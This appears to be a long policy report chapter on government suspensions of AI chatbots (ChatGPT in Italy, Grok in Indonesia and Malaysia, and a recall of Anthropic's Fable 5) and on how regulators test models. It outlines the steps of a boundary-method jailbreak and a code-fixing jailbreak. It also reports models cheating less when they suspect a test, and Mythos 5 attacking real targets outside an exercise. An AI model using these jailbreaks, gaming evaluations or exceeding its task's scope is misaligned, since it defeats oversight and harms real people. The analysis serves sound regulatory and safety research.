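### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to cut off public access to a major chatbot. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

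Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the company did not check users' ages, and the Garante objected that children could therefore receive unsuitable answers.

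The legal power came from Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a data protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The article does not mention AI and applies to any organisation that handles personal data. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so the Garante could act on its own. If OpenAI had been based in Ireland, the Garante would normally have had to leave the case to the Irish regulator.

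The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under an emergency procedure, and the full board confirmed it afterwards. The order took effect immediately, without a prior hearing. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March.

The ban on processing Italian users' data in effect banned ChatGPT in Italy, because the service cannot answer users without processing what they type. The order applied to OpenAI's service, not the underlying technology, so Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

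OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video on 5 April, and within a week the regulator published its conditions for lifting the order. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain its use of data, choose a proper legal basis for training, and let people object to the use of their data or ask for corrections. This included people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data might be in its training set. OpenAI also had to ask users their age, then produce a plan for verifying it by 31 May and have the system itself in place by 30 September. The Garante also wanted a public information campaign.

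ChatGPT returned in Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had added clearer notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age. It had not stopped ChatGPT from making false statements about real people, which no chatbot developer could have done in a month. The Garante instead accepted a way for people to have such information corrected or removed.

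### The court case over ChatGPT

The Garante continued its investigation after the suspension and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, and had failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 leak. It also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

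A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, almost three years after ChatGPT went offline. The annulment concerned the later penalty, so it did not settle whether the emergency order had been justified. OpenAI had restored its service by meeting the regulator's conditions long before a judge considered the evidence. As with Fable 5, the court process was too slow to affect how long users were without the service.

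### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

The blocks on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, followed much more visible harm. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network that Grok is built into, began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok often posted the results publicly, and some of the images showed children.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026. It was not satisfied with their replies, which relied mainly on users reporting bad images after Grok had made them. On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such images.

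Indonesia acted first, on 10 January. Its communications ministry had found that Grok lacked effective safeguards to stop people from turning photographs of Indonesians into pornographic images. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity, and her ministry summoned X's representatives. Malaysia restricted Grok the next day and said it would restore access once effective safeguards were in place.

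Neither government had to prove that Grok could cause harm, because anyone could see the images on X. Later, on 22 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has previously sued, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Even if the estimate is much too high, the harm had already happened, whereas the American government based its order against Fable 5 on what somebody might do with a jailbreak.

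The blocks were incomplete. Internet providers could block Grok's website, but the Guardian found that the chatbot's account on X still answered users in both countries. People could also use a VPN. To remove Grok completely, the governments would have had to block X as well or get X to turn the feature off. Blocking a service through internet providers does not require the developer's help, but it is a weaker form of recall than making the developer stop the service.

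On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia's regulator met the company on 21 January and lifted its restriction two days later, after confirming that X had added safety measures. The regulator said it would continue to monitor the service. Indonesia allowed Grok back on 1 February, after X sent its ministry a letter describing the steps it had taken. The condition was that officials could test those steps and restore the block if they found new violations.

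### Comparing the three suspensions

| | Italy and ChatGPT | Indonesia and Grok | Malaysia and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 31 March 2023 | 10 January 2026 | 11 January 2026 |
| Restored | 28 April 2023 | 1 February 2026 | 23 January 2026 |
| Did a statute name the power beforehand? | Yes, a ban on processing personal data | Yes, cutting access to unlawful content | Only indirectly, through network companies' duty to help prevent offences |
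| Had actual harm occurred? | Yes, a data leak, though most grounds were legal breaches or risks | Yes, sexual images of real people | Yes, sexual images of real people |
| Were the conditions for return published? | Yes, in detail and with deadlines | In general terms | In general terms |

All three governments relied on laws older than the chatbots. The GDPR fitted the Italian case best, because it explicitly allows the regulator to impose a ban and the Garante's complaints were about personal data. Indonesia's law on electronic information has let the government cut off access to unlawful content since 2016, and a 2020 ministerial regulation forbids online services to host or spread it. It is debatable whether a power over unlawful content justifies blocking a whole chatbot, which also answers millions of harmless questions. Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998 raised a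 similar difficulty. It makes obscene content an offence and requires network companies to help prevent offences, and the regulator has long used that duty to get websites blocked.

These laws suit some dangers much better than others. The Garante could act because ChatGPT processed personal data, and the two Asian governments could act because Grok's images were probably illegal. All three would have had a less obvious legal basis for acting against a chatbot that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The EU's Article 93 fills that gap for Italy because it covers systemic risks whether or not personal data is involved.

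The evidence of harm was strongest in the Grok cases, which probably made the blocks easier to defend than Italy's order. Many Italians had been using ChatGPT without noticing any harm, and some politicians, including the deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini, called the ban excessive. But because Indonesia and Malaysia acted only after the harm had occurred, their blocks could not restore the privacy of the women and children in the pictures.

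Italy set the clearest conditions for return. It gave OpenAI a list of tasks with dates, and outsiders could check whether the company had done them. ChatGPT was still offline for longer than Grok was in Malaysia or Indonesia, but OpenAI had several problems to fix and xAI had one main one. In the Grok cases, officials made the general aim clear enough, but X and the regulators agreed privately on what would count as an effective safeguard. Another company with an image generator could learn from the Italian conditions what it would have to change, but could learn from the Malaysian and Indonesian announcements only that it had to stop people from making the images at issue.

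## What regulators can learn before and after release

Before a model comes out, regulators judge it mainly from tests. Once the public is using it, they can also learn from millions of conversations, outside researchers and actual incidents, but attackers can use the model too. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the White House two days after the launch. How much weight the warning deserved depends on what testers had already found.

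### Tests before release

Capability tests measure what a model can do without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which the company published on launch day, reports several. In one, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.8 a set of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked each model to turn them into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

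The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early versions of Mythos 5 attack simulated networks. The model fully took over a poorly protected company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It never completed the attack on a similar network with basic defences, or on one that controlled industrial equipment. No staff defended the networks, so the results may overstate what the model could do to a real company.

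These results give a regulator an idea of the possible damage if the safeguards failed. To find out how easily they fail, people have to attack them. The system card describes several such attempts:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
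| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on each of two methods | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |

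Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. But AISI had partial success within hours and was still trying to extend it when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that it had worked in a short period and that its speed did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models.

The bug bounty results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Most attempts were on Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical. Participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it. An attacker with an ordinary API account after launch could do both.

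Good test results can also go out of date when someone invents a better attack. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had survived 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February, AISI developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that works even when the attacker sees only whether the model refuses.

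In the boundary method, an attacker starts with harmful prompts that the model always refuses, then distorts their text until some get through. The attacker adjusts the attack to raise the share that gets through while gradually removing the distortion, until the prompts read normally and still work. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Trajectory Labs tried the boundary method for about five days on Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, which is a better sign for Fable 5 than the January result.

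A limited preview adds reports from people using the model for real work, though mostly from security teams whose version has fewer safeguards than the public one. It also tests whether the company can limit access to its chosen partners. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach. Test attacks on the model's safeguards would not have revealed that weakness.

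### How many sessions it takes to find a fault

Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10,000 sessions. The chance that a single session is free of it is 1 − p, where p is 0.0001. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all n of them are free of it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears in about one of every 10,000 sessions, testers who run 5,000 sessions have about a 39% chance of seeing it. They need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance, and with 100,000 they are almost certain to see it. Once released, a popular model can pass 100,000 sessions very quickly. After a million sessions, the fault will have appeared about 100 times, which may be enough for engineers to work out its cause.

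This is a good argument for learning from public use about accidental faults, such as a coding model deleting the wrong files when two folders have similar names, but somebody still has to notice the fault and report it.

The formula is a poor guide to jailbreaks because attackers look for them on purpose. It gives every session the same chance of success, but skilled testers choose requests that are likely to work and learn from each refusal. If that raises their chance to 1 in 50 per attempt, they have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The boundary method is even more systematic, since each round builds on the previous one. The 39% figure could greatly understate the chance that experts would find a jailbreak in 5,000 sessions.

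For ordinary users, the formula has the opposite error and overstates what their conversations can reveal. People who ask for recipes or help with spreadsheets may never encounter a weakness in the cyber safeguards, so 100,000 of their conversations might reveal nothing about it. A public launch produces evidence about jailbreaks mainly because a few new users look for them.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can prove. If testers see no success in n independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 2,000 private submissions on Fable 5, that is 0.15%, or about one success in 670 attempts. An attacker with automated tools could easily make that many attempts. Once one succeeds, the attacker can reuse or publish the technique, and the success rate for everyone else rises sharply.

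### Researchers, logs and incidents after release

Outside researchers can test a public model on a scale that the bug bounty did not allow. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a team at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence made hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The team counted an apparent success only if at least four of the five AI models that checked it agreed.

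Checks like this matter because many reported jailbreaks turn out to be harmless or mistaken. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that when a researcher claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so a user could easily mistake the weaker model's answer for a successful jailbreak.

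Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Logs can show whether people are actually misusing the model, which no test can do. But a reviewer can miss an attack that looks like ordinary programming. Because the company holds the logs, officials also depend on it to search them properly and report what it finds. Logs also expire, so a company that keeps them for 30 days and learns of a technique on day 45 can no longer check whether anyone used it in the first two weeks.

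Incidents such as Grok's creation of sexual images of real people are the strongest evidence of harm, but that evidence comes too late to protect the first victims. Incidents can also happen during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had turned on internet access, and the cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

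This happened in July, after the recall of Mythos 5 had ended. AISI had tested the model's cyber skills before launch and found them similar to those of Mythos Preview. Those tests measured how well it could attack a network, not whether it would stay within the network it was told to attack.

### Did Amazon find anything new?

After Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and write an exploit, Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and much cheaper.

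This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what attackers already had. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak technique, because Amazon might have tried it on easy flaws that any model could find, and someone else might have used it on hard ones. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 could in principle help attackers much more than a jailbreak of Opus 4.8.

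Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capabilities unique to Mythos. Testers could check this by using the technique on difficult targets and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5 without safeguards. Anthropic did not publish such a comparison or say how many attempts each of the weaker models needed.

CAISI's tests of the safeguards might have settled the matter, but Anthropic reported the favourable verdict without describing the tests. Anthropic is also not an independent source on its own product. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, states that CAISI verified that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic's announcement does not attribute that figure to CAISI.

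Outsiders also lack Amazon's report and the risk evaluation that BIS says it based the order on. The number of jailbreaks is unclear. CNAS writes that officials heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon "and several other companies", while Anthropic understood that the government had received one. Several independent discoveries would suggest that the weakness was easy to find, even if each discovery was harmless.

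The public evidence suggests that Amazon mostly confirmed a known weakness. Anthropic had disclosed on launch day that AISI could get answers about "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", the same kind of work as in Amazon's report. It had also said it expected its classifiers to hold up against top experts for "several days". Officials who had read the system card should not have been surprised that someone found a partial jailbreak in the first week.

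Amazon's report did add evidence that the jailbreak was easy. Anthropic itself described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Almost any programmer could make this request without the expertise in breaking safeguards that AISI's staff have. Officials had reason to ask for a quick investigation, because if a simple technique turns out to unlock something dangerous, it will spread faster than a difficult one.

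Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor is also debatable. Its later guide to the safeguards puts exploit development in the "high-risk dual use" category, which Fable 5 should block. The model had written exploit code for Amazon, so the safeguards had failed to block something Anthropic wanted blocked. The company's better argument is that the failure did no harm, because other public models would have written the same code.

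### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft of its scale for rating jailbreaks, which it calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
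| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

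The assessor adds up the scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for instance because no fix will be available soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

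Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Getting a model to find the same flaw today would give no capability gain, because every security scanner now detects it, so the jailbreak would be CJS-0.

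If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's jailbreak is probably also CJS-0. It would score highly for ease of use, but the assessor would stop before scoring that axis. An official who believed David Sacks's description of a working cyberweapon would give a high score for capability gain. The scale would not have ended the June dispute, but it would have reduced much of it to a question that testers could answer quickly by giving other models the same task.

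### Could a score justify a recall?

Anthropic's draft does not set a level at which a company should withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. A government could add its own thresholds, for example by requiring a fix within days at CJS-3 and allowing a recall at CJS-4 if the company cannot block the technique.

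Such a rule would be much more predictable than the June order. It could also help end a recall, because officials would have to score the jailbreak again after a fix, or when other tools caught up. But a score that depends on other tools can fall even if the model is no safer. If several companies released models that helped attackers equally, a jailbreak of any one of them would score low for capability gain, even though attackers had become more dangerous overall.

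The scale also covers only jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. It would not have helped officials decide about Mythos 5, whose partners did not need a jailbreak to use its cyber capabilities. A recall over biological weapons or a model's own behaviour would need a different measure.

Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's proposal. CVSS gave the industry a shared way to describe how severe flaws are, but organisations used its scores to decide what to fix first, even though the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting the flaw. CISA has since replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that uses more factors.

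The newsletter argues that jailbreak scores need similar context. The same technique is much more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. This is a strong objection to ordering a repair at one company based on the score alone, but it matters less for a recall, because officials deciding whether to shut down a model everywhere have to consider its most dangerous uses.

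Ownership of the scale is a bigger problem for a recall threshold. Several of the companies drafting it with Anthropic sell models that it would rate. The rule against lowering a score does not stop a company from initially scoring a jailbreak of its own model too low. Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the work to an independent organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. OWASP has its own AI vulnerability scoring system, now at version 0.8, which the newsletter's author discloses having helped to found. Anthropic is represented there too, so the move would reduce its influence but not remove it.

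CNAS had proposed a different test four days before Anthropic's first outline. It would rate a jailbreak's universality, its depth, the danger of what it unlocks, and how widely available it is. Depth means whether the technique works for a single question, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft does not rate depth separately, although AISI's results on Fable 5 depended on that difference.

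CNAS would also have the government do this work. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and then assess the risk. Their assessment would be a better basis for a recall than a company's own score, because the agencies could compare models and have none to sell. Responses could range from a patch to cutting off public access, though CNAS does not specify how severe a jailbreak must be to warrant each.

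Under either system, discovering a jailbreak would not be enough for a recall. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards more completely in April than Amazon broke Fable 5's in June, but the government did not use export controls to take GPT-5.5 offline. Officials could defend treating the two models differently by pointing to the stronger model behind Fable 5's safeguards, but they would have to show that the jailbreak gave access to those stronger capabilities.

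### Models that suspect a test

Testing before release is also limited because models increasingly recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, regulators may approve a model that behaves worse with customers than it did in testing.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this problem. Drawing on its tests of models before release, the institute found that several properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some were weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-launch test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its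 reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

A model can consider this possibility without changing what it does, so the 96% figure does not show that the tests were misleading. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 give more direct evidence. In those audits, which used tools that examine the model's internal activity, a judge model found that awareness of testing had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

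After Fable 5.2 was released, peralice (2026) tested it on a task where it could cheat, as described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a regulator who relied on obvious tests could underestimate a newer model's cheating several times over.

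Awareness can also make dangerous behaviour look harmless. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A company could dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, since Mythos 5 had also assumed that real people were simulated.

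This problem is most serious when officials want to know whether a model will deceive its users or escape control. It matters less for jailbreak tests like those on Fable 5, where separate classifiers block many requests whether or not the main model detects signs of a test.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, argues that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests that examine them only from outside. Anthropic tries to reduce the problem by running realistic tests that use its own code and by studying what happens inside the model. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, which could let its evaluators do similar work. An American agency acting under the June order gets only the access that the company agrees to provide.

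### What holds and recalls stop regulators from learning

A hold gives testers more time. AISI was extending its jailbreak of Fable 5 when the model came out, and one more week might have shown whether the jailbreak could be used to complete long attacks. But during a hold, officials can't learn how the public would use the model, how often the safeguards would block ordinary work, or what thousands of independent researchers would find. They won't learn these things from a longer hold either if the same testers keep running similar tests.

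A limited preview provides some of this evidence, but its partners are a poor sample of the public. A bank's security team won't use a model the way a student or a criminal would, and it has agreed to rules that a criminal would ignore.

After a recall, officials still have the evidence gathered before the shutdown, including any logs the company saved, and the company can keep testing privately, but officials get no new evidence from users. Anthropic launched a programme for security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but said they could start only "once available". While the model was offline, the public could not help find the next weakness or show how often the new classifier interrupted harmless coding.

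The June order also shut out foreign government testers. If it had stayed in force through July, AISI would have needed an American licence to run the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. Such exercises carry risks, and AISI no longer enables internet access in its cyber tests by default. But without this exercise, regulators would have known less about a model that American organisations were already using again.

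## Effects on competition and customers

Anthropic could not sell Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026, and OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations for 12 days. Both companies' sales soon recovered. The episodes may have done longer-lasting harm to customers' trust in American models, particularly abroad, but the evidence for this is mostly what people said rather than what they bought.

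### The cost of a delayed launch

By August, OpenAI's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the launch of GPT-5.6 in July helped revive the company's growth after a slow start to the year.

An increase of that size is worth about $28 million a day. If GPT-5.6 caused all of it and the hold delayed it by 12 days, the hold cost OpenAI about $340 million in sales. The real figure is probably lower, since OpenAI's other products may have been growing too.

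Competitors normally gain when a company delays a launch. But Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for the first five days of the GPT-5.6 preview, so Anthropic had only about a week when it could sell its best model to everyone and OpenAI could not.

The preview partners got 12 days with a model that their competitors could not buy. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the Fable 5 shutdown, quotes Sam Altman's objection, "I don't like the government picking winners and losers". None of the partners has published what it gained. Twelve days is a short head start for most businesses, but the first partners for Claude Mythos Preview had been using that model for two months when Fable 5 came out. They included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already had large advantages over smaller firms.

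### What the recall cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in June, largely because of the government's order, but later rebounded. Anthropic has not published the cost of the shutdown, so any figure is a rough estimate.

Ramp, a corporate card and spending software company, found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that once Fable 5 was back, it accounted for 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models over about a month. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Fable 5 would have earned 11.4% of revenue at that quarter's daily rate, Anthropic lost about $400 million in the 19 days it was unavailable, or less than 3% of a quarter's sales.

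That is probably too high, because Anthropic was earning less in June than it did later, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which it also sells. The shutdown also saved Anthropic some money. The company had planned to include Fable 5 in paid subscriptions for two weeks before charging extra, and AI companies often lose money on their most powerful models in this early period. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the government in effect shortened this subsidy.

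The estimate leaves out any customers who lost interest in Fable 5 while it was gone. Fable 5 did sell less well than its closest rival, GPT-5.6 Sol. It made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of their OpenAI tokens. But Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes this mainly to price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Sol.

Kharazian also blames data retention rules, which the August report attributes to the Trump administration. But Anthropic required customers to accept 30-day retention when it launched the model, so the recall does not explain this problem. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports users' complaints that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding after it returned with a new classifier. The recall does help to explain those complaints. Some users also complained about limits on their subscriptions, but Anthropic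 had planned to charge extra even before the government intervened.

### Where customers went

The best public data on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* calculated each company's share of the tokens that users sent through it:

| Week | Anthropic | Z.AI (GLM models) | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
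| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

According to the analysis, Z.AI's new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% between the second and fourth weeks, while OpenRouter's total traffic grew from 29 trillion to 32 trillion tokens.

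The timing suggests that much of Z.AI's growth came from its new model, GLM-5.2, rather than from customers who had lost Fable 5. GLM traffic fell below its usual level over the weekend after the order and was still low on Monday 15 June. It rose more than fivefold on Tuesday, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.2. A new model at a tenth of Fable 5's price would have attracted developers anyway, though the shutdown may have made more of them willing to try it.

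Other figures in the table also look less dramatic in context. Google and DeepSeek lost share over the same two weeks without any government order against them. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak in launch week, but by only 1.5 points from the week before. Z.AI's starting share of zero seems to leave out its older model, GLM-5.1, which had nearly 2% of the traffic.

OpenRouter's users also switch models more easily than most businesses do, and many had already moved to Chinese models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts Chinese open models at more than half of the platform's usage in June, up from about 2% in mid-2025.

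Ramp's data covers more ordinary businesses and shows no sign of an exodus. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic was 41% in May, according to MEXC. It rose 1.1 points in July to 43.5%, which implies that it had also risen in June, to about 42.4%. By August it was 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. This measure would not detect a business that kept paying Anthropic but moved half of its work elsewhere. It also excludes foreign businesses, which had the most reason to leave.

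Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was recalled in June, so few companies had built it deeply into their products. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's view that this limited the direct losses. A recall six months after launch would have broken many more products. Even if Anthropic had restored access to Americans alone, some customers would still have had work to do. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might need controls on any internal tool or automated agent that sent requests to the model, in case a foreign employee was using it indirectly.

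### Investors and the filing to go public

Investors reacted mildly to the order. A contract that let traders bet on the value of Anthropic, which was still a private company, fell 3.7% afterwards, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. Only $8.6 million of these contracts were outstanding, so the price reflects the opinions of a small number of traders.

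FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares estimates from before and after the shutdown began. The central estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after its initial public offering (IPO) stayed near $1.1 trillion, but the low end of the range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The estimated chance of an IPO by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to about 78%. Most of these declines reversed when Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast made during the shutdown.

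Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the government could do something similar again. It warned that this could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and employees, whatever the final outcome (Reuters, in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also mentioned possible "material revenue losses", apparently in connection with the government's actions in February, when Trump told agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

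Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn investors about changes in policy. Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so Anthropic's warning is weak evidence that customers were leaving. But Anthropic, unlike most companies, could cite a case in which the government had already taken its best product off the market.

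### Unequal treatment and conflicts of interest

The government restricted Fable 5 and left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale, although Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later regarded the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 also had the capabilities it described.

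Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud services, but it also sells its own models and those of other developers, which made the decision look worse. Analysts interviewed for *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) disagreed that Amazon was simply alarmed by what its researchers had found. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, said Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group argued that Amazon was behind in building frontier models and would not suffer much if the leading developer had a setback.

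Hinchcliffe's argument leaves out how much Amazon stood to lose. Roytburg reports that Anthropic had accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Amazon also told Anthropic about the jailbreak before raising it with the White House, which a company trying to sabotage a competitor would be unlikely to do. Amazon did have a conflict of interest, but it gave the company reasons both to report the problem and to keep quiet.

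The Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence of hostility from the government itself. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

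Officials deny favouritism. David Sacks said the recall had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute, and CEPA reports that the White House called the recall "a last resort" after a warning from a trusted partner. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company it restricted. But OpenAI received a request, not an order, and critics were already attacking the Anthropic order as unfair. The request is therefore limited evidence of how officials would have treated OpenAI in early June.

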